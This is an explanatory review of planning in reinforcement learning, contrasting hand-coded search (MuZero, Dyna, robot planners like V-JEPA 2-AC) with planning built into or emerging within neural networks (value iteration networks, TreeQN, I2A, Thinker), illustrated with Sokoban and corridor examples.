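# Planning as a learned part of an agent's representations, and planning as a separate hand-coded module

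## What planning is, and what it means for it to be learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its *environment*. Some agents respond to each situation directly, much as a practised driver brakes at a red light. Others plan, which means they first work out what would follow from the actions open to them. Traditionally, programmers wrote the search procedure, the description of the environment it searched through, and the rule that ended the search and passed an action on. Later researchers have asked how much of this an agent can learn instead, and whether a neural network with no planning module can come to plan because planning earns more reward.

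At each time step, the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. Sutton and Barto (2018) list the other elements in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. The *value function* estimates how much reward the agent will receive from a given state onwards, so a state that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value if good states tend to follow it. Some agents also have a *world model*, which predicts the next state and the reward if the agent takes a given action. Agents that train or act with an explicit world model are *model-based*, and agents without one are *model-free*.

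The agent's task is to find a policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t}\right]$$

Here R_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices.

### Sokoban

Much of the evidence about learned planning comes from a single puzzle game, Sokoban. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and has to get every box onto a target. It pushes a box one square by stepping into it, provided the square beyond is free, and it cannot pull boxes. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used a 10-by-10 grid, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used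 an 8-by-8 grid, both with four boxes.

A much smaller level is enough to show the difficulty. In the level below, # is a wall, @ is the agent, $ is the only box, and the dot is the box's target.

```
#####
# @ #
# $ #
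## .#
#####
```

The agent stands directly above the box, and the target is one row down and one column to the right of the box. Pushing the box down makes the level unsolvable, even though it looks like progress because the box ends up right beside the target. The box then has a wall below it and a wall to its left, and the agent would have to stand where the left-hand wall is to push it right. The solution takes six moves: left, down, right (which pushes the box right), up, right, down (which pushes it onto the target). The agent could first push the box in any of four directions, but only pushing it right keeps the level solvable.

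The immediate reward doesn't show that the careless push has made the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 10 for completing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for removing one and −0.01 for every step, and ended each attempt after 120 steps. Without discounting, the six-move solution has a total reward of 10.94, while the careless push followed by wandering until time runs out has a total of −1.20. The reward for the first step is −0.01 in both cases. To tell the two apart at that point, an agent needs either a value function that already assigns a low value to the cornered box or some way of looking ahead.

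Large Sokoban levels are hard for any method. Bush and colleagues cite Joseph Culberson's 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the puzzle. No known algorithm solves every level quickly.

### Planning before a move and planning during training

An agent with a world model can use it at two different times. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe *decision-time planning* as computation that ends in choosing one action for the current state. The agent typically runs the model forward from that state, compares the outcomes, acts, and discards the intermediate results. On the small level, it would simulate the downward push, find that the box gets stuck, simulate the way round,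 and step left. It would then plan from scratch at the next state.

*Background planning* uses the model to improve the policy or value function during training, with no look-ahead when the agent acts. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with Dyna, in which the agent learns a model from real experience and applies the same learning rule to both real experience and experience imagined with the model. They tested a simple version in a maze with 47 states. Without planning, the agent took about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal performance. With five imagined updates per real step, it took about five attempts, and with fifty it took three. A Sokoban agent trained this way might imagine many cornered boxes, learn a low value for them, and later avoid the downward push by a quick look-up.

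Imagined experience is only as accurate as the model that generates it. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and the basic Dyna agent never found it. Its model didn't include the shortcut, so more planning only made the agent less likely to try that way. Alver and Precup compared background and decision-time planning in tasks that call for quick responses and found that neither was better in general. Background planning did better when they compared the classical forms of each, but decision-time planning could match or beat it in modern forms.

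The question of how planning connects with acting is most pressing at decision time, when something has to end deliberation and produce a move. From here on, "planning" on its own means decision-time planning, as it does for Bush and colleagues.

### Where planning and acting come apart

A planning agent can be split at three points, and a designer can write or learn each of them separately.

The first is the *representation* in which the agent holds its plan. A planner might store a Sokoban level as a list of box coordinates while the policy network reads an image of the board. In Alver and Precup's formal set-up, the world model and the value function have separate encoders and state spaces. These generally differ, so the set-up assumes a function that translates the model's states into those of the value function. In a real agent, somebody has to build or train that function, and the part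 of the agent that acts can't use any information lost in translation.

A programmer may write out the whole *procedure* that forms the plan, for instance as a search that tries every sequence of pushes up to a fixed length. Training may instead shape the procedure, and then nobody needs to know its steps in advance.

The last part is the *switch*, which decides when the agent stops planning and starts acting. A common hand-written rule is to simulate a fixed number of moves and then take the best action found. This is easy to understand and makes the amount of computation per decision predictable, but the agent computes as much before walking down an empty corridor as before a push that could make the level unsolvable.

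Weng, Zheng and Wu (2022) object to this arrangement in *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines*, the text of a patent application. It describes a network that a teacher trains to think first and act afterwards. In conventional reinforcement learning, they write, planning is usually a module apart from execution, and the transition between the two is "handcrafted and hard-coded". They add that the execution module often uses a different representation from the planner's. Their objection is much more to the hard-coded transition and the difference in representation than to the search procedure. They describe usual practice without measuring how the separation affects performance, so their account is better read as a statement of the design problem than as evidence that separate modules perform worse.

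An agent can learn one of the three parts without learning the others. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, learns its world model but searches it with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that programmers wrote. Calling an agent's planning "learned" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which part is learned.

### What counts as planning

Researchers also disagree about what planning is, and for a model-free agent the disagreement decides almost everything.

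Sutton and Barto define planning as choosing a course of action by "considering possible future situations before they are actually experienced". They give this definition while explaining what models are for, and they contrast methods that use models and planning with model-free methods, which they describe as explicit trial-and-error learners and "almost the opposite of planning". On this view, planning is explicit look-ahead with a world model. Taken alone, though, the quoted definition could also cover a network that considers futures somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

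Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define planning more narrowly still. They limit the term to algorithms that use a model and store only a temporary solution covering some of the states. By that definition, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, counts as model-based reinforcement learning and not as planning, because it also keeps a permanent solution in a trained network. Yet AlphaZero searches through thousands of positions, and few people would deny that this is planning. The definition works well enough for its purpose, which is to sort algorithms into families.

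Guez and colleagues argue that definitions of planning based on explicit look-ahead emphasise a mechanism and neglect its effect, which is foresight. They question whether a definition should deny that a deep network is effectively planning if it has been trained to copy a planner's decisions almost perfectly. Their own approach, which they call behaviourist, looks for three properties in an agent's behaviour. The agent should cope with new situations drawn from a huge space of possibilities. It should learn from relatively little data, as a learner can often pick up the rules of chess far more easily than the value of every position. And it should do better when it has more time to think, especially where mistakes are irreversible.

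An outside observer can test all of this without examining the network's internals, but mechanisms other than planning might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues raise this objection to the evidence on the DRC, a general-purpose recurrent network that Guez and colleagues trained without a world model. The DRC's behaviour might come from a complicated set of learned rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues therefore define planning by what happens inside the agent. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This keeps the core of the model-based definition but does not require a separate world model, since the agent may predict consequences by any method. A network that can do this may well have what amounts to a world model,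 as a sceptic could point out, but researchers would have to discover that by studying the network. A definition that requires an explicit model rules out the possibility in advance.

Suppose a network trained only by reward, with no world model, sees the small level for the first time. It steps left and down, pushes the box right, and then solves the level. For Sutton and Barto, the network did not plan because it is model-free, and no further experiment could change that. Guez and colleagues would want to test it on many more levels before judging. They would check how well it does on puzzles it has never seen, how many levels it needed in training, and whether it solves more when forced to stand still before its first move.

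Bush and colleagues would check whether the agent's activations encode a route for the box, right and then down, before the agent moves. They would also check whether a route through the fatal corner appears and is then replaced by a better one, and whether the agent follows a new route if a researcher overwrites the encoded one.

A second, hypothetical network shows why the last two approaches can disagree. It has learned only two habits, which are to push boxes towards targets and never to push a box into a corner that is not a target. These habits solve the small level with exactly the same pushes. With a few dozen more habits, the network might solve many unfamiliar levels and look like a planner by the first of Guez and colleagues' marks, even though it holds no sequence of future actions. Extra thinking time should help it less than it would help a planner, which is one reason that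 benefiting from extra time is stronger evidence of planning than a high score.

The behavioural definition is the practical choice for comparing agents whose internals nobody can read. But it is too coarse to show whether planning has become part of an agent's own representations, because an agent could pass every behavioural test and researchers still wouldn't know whether it has a plan or where the plan is held. The definition of Bush and colleagues addresses that question directly, but it requires researchers to guess what form a plan might take before looking for it.

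### "Emergent" in two senses

The word "emergent" appears throughout this literature, but it can include behaviour that was explicitly taught. Weng and colleagues call a representation emergent when it forms through the system's own interaction with the world, without concepts that a programmer wrote in. They also call planning and acting in their network emergent because the network learns the transitions from experience, even though a teacher explicitly trains it when to think and when to move, and the programmer defines those behaviours.

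Bush and colleagues call planning emergent when it appears without a training signal that directly targets it. A Sokoban agent is rewarded for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and no teacher demonstrates a plan to it. Emergent planning is a narrower category than learned planning, because planning instilled by a teacher is learned but not emergent. Finding a plan in a network that was taught to plan shows that the teaching worked, whereas finding one in a network trained on reward alone is evidence of what ordinary training can produce. The reward still encourages planning indirectly, because one careless push can forfeit a level and an agent that looks ahead will therefore earn more than one that does not.

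## Agents with a separate planner

### Planner and controller in robotics

Robots had separate planners long before reinforcement-learning agents did. Classically, one program searches over symbolic descriptions of actions and passes the resulting list of steps to a controller, which moves the motors. Nau, Ghallab and Traverso (2015), in *Blended Planning and Acting*, illustrate this division with a service robot that delivers packages indoors. A conventional planner can easily break "take o7 to room23" into taking object o7, going to room23 and depositing o7. For this, it needs only a *descriptive* model, which lists each action's required conditions and effects. Opening a door on the way requires an *operational* model, which is a program for carrying out the action. The right program depends on whether the door slides or turns, which way it opens and what handle it has, and the robot learns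 these details only when it reaches the door.

The planner represents room23 as a single symbol, while the controller treats it as a large set of possible coordinates. Nau and colleagues listed how to map one to the other in a principled way as an open research problem. Most of the systems they reviewed use different representations for planning and acting, and keep the two stages separate even when the robot alternates between them. A planner can therefore search without error and still produce a bad plan, such as one that treats "go to room23" as a single reliable step when the door is jammed.

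Their proposed remedy is for programmers to write one set of "refinement methods", with no learning involved, that both the planner and the acting engine would use. Each method consists of a task, its preconditions and a short program. The planner would simulate the choices open to the acting engine and pick the most promising. They still considered a fuller integration, with planning built into the acting engine itself, a "blue sky" idea.

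Other researchers added learning to one part at a time, either the planner or the controller. *From semantics to execution* (2019) describes one system whose planner sets subgoals for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and another that learns the planner's description of the world by clustering the effects of actions. Some agents built from language models also separate the planner from the executor.

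### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept a hand-written search but trained almost everything it works on. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a perfect simulator of the game's rules. MuZero has no simulator and learns three functions instead:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

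The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, which gives each action a probability, and a value v. The superscript k is the number of imagined steps from the present.

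Training runs the model for five imagined steps alongside a recorded game and adjusts all three functions together to reduce one loss:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here u is the reward the agent received, z is a value target based on how the game continued, and π is the distribution over moves that the search recommended at that point. The final term keeps the network's weights θ small. The loss does not require a hidden state to resemble the board or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. The loss also trains the policy network to predict the search's recommendations, and the network then guides later searches.

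Before each move, MuZero builds a tree with the current hidden state at its root and an action on each branch. It does so through repeated *simulations*, each of which starts at the root and descends by choosing the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left[c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right]$$

Q is the average value from earlier simulations that took the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P, the *prior*, is the probability that the policy network gave the action, and N is the number of earlier simulations that took it. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The second part of the score is larger for actions with a high prior that few simulations have taken. When a simulation reaches an untried action, g computes the next hidden state, f evaluates it, and the algorithm adds it to the tree. The algorithm then updates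 Q and N for every action on the path back to the root.

The small Sokoban level from the previous section can serve for one selection step. Suppose that a half-trained policy network favours the careless downward push and that 25 simulations have already passed through the root. Leaving out the upward move into the wall, the invented figures might be:

| Action | Prior P | Visits N | Value Q | Bonus | Score |
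|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.60 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Left | 0.30 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Right | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The square root of 25 is 5 and the bracket comes to about 1.251, so each move's bonus is 6.26 times its prior, divided by one plus its visit count. The next simulation goes left, although the policy network gives down a higher prior. If it returns a value of 0.59, the average for left rises to (8 × 0.50 + 0.59) / 9 = 0.51 and its visit count rises to 9. If the prior had been more lopsided, with 0.89 on down and 0.01 on left, the same visits and values would have given scores of 0.72 and 0.51, and the simulation would have explored the careless push again.

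The search ends after a fixed number of simulations, 800 in the board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero then draws its move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root:

$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

The *temperature* T sets how strongly MuZero favors the most visited action. If 50 simulations ended with 30 visits for left, 16 for down and 4 for right, MuZero would choose left with probability 60% at T = 1 and 92% at T = 0.25. For Atari, the programmers lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 at set points in training.

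MuZero learns the representation, but programmers wrote the planning procedure and the switch. The world model, policy and value function all use the same hidden state, so MuZero has no equivalent of the room23 problem. Schrittwieser and colleagues had objected to building the representation, model and planner separately, because an agent then can't shape its representation and model to suit the planner. MuZero's plan is still stored in a table of visits and values whose format the programmers chose, and the learned functions can steer the search but can't change its steps.

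MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and outscored R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Dyna plans without a switch

Dyna plans in the background, so it has no switch of this kind. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes it as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model. According to *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012), planning, acting and learning in Dyna each run as fast as they can without waiting for one another.

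This also avoids translation between planner and actor, because planning directly changes the values or policy that the agent acts on. It needs less experience but more computation. In one comparison in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996), Dyna took 62,000 steps to find an optimal policy, while Q-learning, a standard model-free method, took 531,000, but Dyna did about six times as much computing.

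Dyna can't spend extra computation on an unfamiliar position, so it depends entirely on what it has already learned. In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (1991), Sutton called the limits of the learning methods then available a significant weakness for tasks too large for a table. Deep networks have since greatly eased those limits, and MuZero relies on them in a similar way when it trains its policy network on the results of search. MuZero's search therefore both chooses moves and trains the network, and we can't tell from MuZero's success which role matters more.

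### What the search contributes

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the two jobs by switching the search off in different places. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

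| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets only) | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7 |
| Training targets and moves during training | 90.3 |
| All of the above, plus moves at test time | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted straight from its policy network kept about nine-tenths of the full score. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained much from it. Search trees only two moves deep were enough to train a reasonable policy, even in Sokoban and Go.

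Schrittwieser and colleagues saw something similar in Atari, where MuZero played well with no search beyond a single evaluation of the policy network. They suggested that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". If so, a hand-written planner can train a network that largely replaces it. We can't tell from these scores whether such a network plans internally or has only stored good responses. The tests may also have been too easy, since most used the same environments as training. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular benchmarks, perhaps including Sokoban, don't fully test sophisticated reasoning.

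They therefore also tested agents on unfamiliar mazes, after training them on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance fell sharply. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

Replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search made performance collapse, even with a perfect simulator. Breadth-first search tries every action in turn, without using the policy network to favor some over others. The value function was the only learned part still in use, so the errors had to come from it. Its estimates were unreliable for actions the agent rarely took, and breadth-first search kept leading the agent to those actions.

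He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found the same weakness in the world model. They trained 80 agents across three games (Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout) and compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence really earned. Over a horizon of h steps, the error is

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

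where r̂ is the model's prediction. For short sequences drawn from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero, and it grew with the horizon. It also grew as the sequence became less likely under the agent's current policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents later learned. This is a serious problem for a planner, because a search can't find a better way of acting if the model doesn't recognise it as better.

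He and colleagues then gave every action the same prior, so that the learned policy no longer guided the search. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than with the true dynamics. Restoring the learned prior improved the results because it kept the simulations close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model was more accurate. With enough simulations, search then beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

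This test was harsher than MuZero's normal use. When search included the value network, the same agents did substantially better than with their policy networks alone. He and colleagues also point out that the findings may not carry over to agents with additional training losses. One such agent, EfficientZero, also trains the model's predicted next hidden state to match the encoding of the state that actually follows, according to *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024).

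Even so, the two studies together suggest that MuZero's planner is less independent than a diagram of its components would imply. The search works well when the policy already favors roughly the right actions. In unfamiliar situations, where a planner should be most useful, the policy guides the search less well, and the model and value function are less accurate.

### Explicit search in 2025 and 2026

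Designers still build agents this way, particularly for robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model from Meta and a version of it, V-JEPA 2-AC, that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements. The researchers trained an encoder on internet video and froze it. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm footage, without rewards or labels for the arm's task.

To set a goal, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that minimises

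$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where z_k and z_g are the encodings of the current view and the goal image, s_k is the position of the arm's gripper, and P is the predicted encoding after T actions. It searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws random candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each with the model, refits the distribution to the best few and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and plans again from the new view.

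In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations and output actions without search, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The results show that search over a learned model can work on a physical robot without training for the specific task. They don't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems also differ in architecture and training data. Each laboratory also ran only ten trials per task.

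Several systems from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Demo-JEPA* combines a world model of this type with the cross-entropy method to imitate a single demonstration. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* keeps the frozen model but replaces random sampling with gradients, computed backwards through the model, to find how each action should change.

*DexLatentWorld* (2026) also uses the cross-entropy method, but it searches over learned motion codes instead of motor commands. The chosen plan describes how particles representing the scene should move, and a separate geometric calculation converts it into the hand and finger positions that would produce that movement. The system therefore still has the translation step that Nau and colleagues described, even though its planner works entirely on learned representations.

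Researchers have also continued to develop tree search. Stochastic MuZero extends MuZero to games of chance such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero extends it to very large or continuous sets of actions. Other researchers want to remove the search altogether, as in *Beyond Action Prediction: Learning Search-Free Planning in Latent Space* (2026).

### Whether to keep the planner separate

An explicit search can use extra time without retraining. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as it had in training, and it did about as well as a search that used the true rules. The benefit depends heavily on the task, and more search helps only while the model and value function remain accurate enough. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. In the tasks of Hamrick and colleagues, the median score was 4.7 points lower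 with 625 simulations than with the usual number.

A separate planner can also take on new goals without a change to its model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts fast adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning if the model is accurate. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, needs only a new image to specify a new goal. MuZero is a much weaker example because its hidden state has to support predictions about the rewards of the task it trained on, and may leave out what a different task would need. How reusable a planner is therefore depends more on how its model was trained than on whether the search is a separate module.

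The third advantage is that people can check what the planner did. The V-JEPA 2 paper plots the planner's score for a range of possible movements in a simple reaching task. The correct movement was 0.1 units along one axis, and the movement the planner scored best was about 0.05 units, in the right direction but about half as far. With MuZero, people can see which moves the search tried and how often. The hidden states are harder to interpret because they don't have to correspond to real positions.

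A separate planner is also vulnerable to model error, and search can make the problem worse by favouring actions whose value the model overestimates. Alver and Precup define an extreme case, in which whichever of two policies looks better in the model is no better, and possibly worse, in reality. Practical systems guard against milder versions by restricting the search. MuZero uses a learned prior, while the V-JEPA 2 researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Both restrictions make the search safer but less likely to discover anything unusual.

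Mismatched representations seem to be the easier problem to solve. Joint training removed most of the mismatch in MuZero, and where a translation step remains, as in DexLatentWorld, it can use well-understood geometry. This is harder when the planner uses symbols like room23.

All of these planners are still limited by a hand-written budget. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action, however easy or hard the movement. It scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. To pick up and place an object, it worked towards an image of the grasp for four steps, then an image of the object near its destination for ten, then the final image for four. If the robot had needed a fifth step to grasp the object, it would still have moved on to the second image after the fourth. A learned switch could shift time from the easy steps to the hard ones, but the agent would need a way to tell which steps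 are hard.

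## Networks built in the shape of a planning algorithm

MuZero's search is a separate program that calls a neural network, and training can't alter the program's steps. From 2016 onwards, several groups put the planning computation inside the network. The programmer still decides the form of the computation, such as a tree of a certain depth, but training sets most of the numbers in it. In the purest versions every planning step is *differentiable*, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the output, and adjust the weights used in planning along with all the others.

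### Value iteration on four squares

Value iteration is a classical algorithm for finding the value of every state when the rewards and the effects of actions are known. It starts from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and repeatedly applies

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_n(s') \right]$$

where P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s'. One pass over all the states is a *sweep*.

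An agent can move left or right in a corridor of four squares, numbered from the left. It earns 1 for stepping into square 4, where the episode ends, and nothing for any other move. The discount γ is 0.9. In the first sweep, only square 3 gains a value, because moving right from it earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. In the second, moving right from square 2 leads to a square now worth 1, so square 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, square 1 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a fourth sweep changes nothing.

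| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

In every square, moving right now gives the highest total inside the brackets, so it is the best action. Each sweep extends the reward's effect on the values by one square, so after two sweeps an agent in square 1 would still have no reason to prefer right to left.

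### Turning a sweep into a network layer

Tamar, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) that a sweep over a map has the same form as a *convolution*, an operation common in image recognition. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum of the nearby values at each position. For the corridor, the "move right" filter adds 1 times the reward for entering the square on the right to 0.9 times that square's value. The "move left" filter does the same for the square on the left.

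After the first sweep, the right-hand filter gives 0, 0.9, 1 and 0 for the four squares, and the left-hand filter gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.9. Taking the larger number at each square gives 0, 0.9, 1 and 0.9. This matches the second sweep of the textbook calculation except at square 4, which the textbook holds at zero because the episode ends there. A filter uses the same weights at every square, so it allows a step back from square 4 to square 3. The error is harmless in this corridor because moving right still scores highest in the first three squares, however many sweeps follow.

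*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis, writes the general version as

$$Q^{(k)}_{s,a} = \sum_{\delta}\left(P^R_{a,\delta}\,\hat R_{s+\delta} + P^V_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}_{s+\delta}\right), \qquad V^{(k)}_s = \max_a Q^{(k)}_{s,a}$$

where δ runs over the neighbouring squares, and P^R and P^V are the filters for rewards and values. A Value Iteration Network (VIN) repeats this pair of operations K times with the same weights. Before the first sweep, a small network turns the picture of the map into the reward map R̂. After the last, the VIN takes the scores for the agent's current square and passes them to another small network, which chooses the action. Training sets the reward map, the filters and the final network. The programmer fixes the grid, the maximum and K, which Tamar and colleagues chose in proportion to the size of the map so that news of the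 goal could reach every square.

Tamar et al. trained value iteration networks (VINs) to imitate shortest paths on random maps with obstacles, then tested them on new maps. On 28-by-28 grids, the VIN reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74% for an ordinary convolutional network. The two networks chose wrong moves at similar rates, but the ordinary network's errors kept it from reaching the goal far more often. When the networks were trained by reinforcement learning on 16-by-16 grids, the VIN succeeded 82.5% of the time and the ordinary network 33.1%.

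Sharing weights between sweeps accounts for part of the benefit. When Tamar and colleagues gave each sweep its own weights, success on 16-by-16 grids fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. A network with separate weights could learn the same computation, but it would have to learn it separately for every sweep.

Tamar and colleagues also applied the method beyond square grids, building a VIN that planned over the main categories of a children's edition of Wikipedia to help an agent find a page matching a query. The VIN made almost no difference when the search began at the root page (1,030 successes in 2,000 queries with it and 1,025 without). When the search began at random pages, where the agent might first have to go back up the tree of categories, it succeeded in 346 of 4,000 queries with the VIN and 304 without.

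The corridor's error at square 4 points to the VIN's main weakness. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) notes that convolution forces the transition probabilities to be the same at every position. A filter can't express that a wall blocks a move, so every action is available in every state, which the 2024 thesis also calls a problem. Training on the grid maps compensated for this by making the reward map very negative at obstacles, so that the planner avoided walls even though its model let it walk through them.

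### Sequences, trees and imagined futures

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, did away with the map. Their network encodes its input as a hidden state and rolls a learned model forward from it. A fixed formula adds up the predicted rewards r, discounts γ and final value v over k imagined steps:

$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\left(r^2 + \gamma^2\left(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k + \gamma^k v^k\right)\dots\right)\right)$$

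The network also learns how much weight to give the estimates from different depths. An imagined step need not match a single real one, and could stand for walking the length of a corridor. The Predictron only predicts values, and its model has no actions to choose between. Silver and colleagues tested it on random mazes and simulated pool. When they used its predictions to pick each opening shot from 256 options, the shots pocketed 27 coloured balls in 50 attempts, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network. Its predictions relied on fewer imagined steps for simple maze paths than for winding ones, although the network computed every step and varied only the weight it gave the later ones.

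*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes two networks that choose actions using a built-in tree search. TreeQN applies a learned transition function to every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed depth of one, two or three, then passes values back from the ends of the branches to the root. ATreeC uses the same tree to output action probabilities. The encoder, transitions, rewards and values are learned, while the shape of the tree and the rule for combining branches are fixed. The rule is a weighted average that favours better branches, so two branches worth 1 and 0 combine to give 0.73. Using an average instead of a maximum lets training adjust every branch rather than only the best one.

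TreeQN learned faster than a standard value network in a box-pushing game and outperformed it there, as well as on average in eight of nine Atari games. In Seaquest, it scored 9,302 with a tree one step deep and 8,241 with two, while the standard network scored 3,465. The second step helped in some games and hurt in others. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from splitting a value into an immediate reward and the value of the next state, which requires little look-ahead.

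Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the trees contained plans, and found that the agents often didn't go on to take the actions on the highest-scoring branch. Training had rewarded good estimates at the root, and the branches could serve as general-purpose computation. Building a tree into a network therefore doesn't ensure that the tree will contain plans.

In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) left more of the interpretation of simulated futures to training. Their agent, I2A, uses a model that is first trained to predict the next image of the game and then frozen. Before each move, I2A simulates one future for every available action, with a learned policy picking the later moves. The programmer fixes the number and length of these futures. A recurrent network learns what information to take from each one and condenses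 it into a list of numbers, which the policy network receives along with the real image.

In Sokoban, I2A solved 85% of levels when it simulated five steps ahead and over 90% with fifteen, while a standard network solved fewer than 60%. I2A did about as well with a deliberately poor model that duplicated or lost objects as the simulation went on. When Weber and colleagues replaced the learned encoder with a sum of the predicted rewards and values, performance with the poor model collapsed. The encoder had apparently learned to disregard the unreliable later frames, which a fixed formula can't do.

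*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) applied the idea to the kind of tree search that MuZero uses. The search repeats a fixed cycle of descending the tree, adding a position and passing information back up, while networks learn what to store and pass on. The system learned by imitating an expert's moves, not from reward. Guez and colleagues report that it solved 84% of Sokoban levels.

### Thinker

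In all these designs, the programmer decides which futures the agent examines, or at least the routine for choosing them. In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the agent also learns which futures to examine. *Thinker* leaves the agent's learning algorithm unchanged and expands the environment to include a learned world model alongside the real game. The agent makes 19 moves in the model before each real move, so one *stage* has K = 20 steps.

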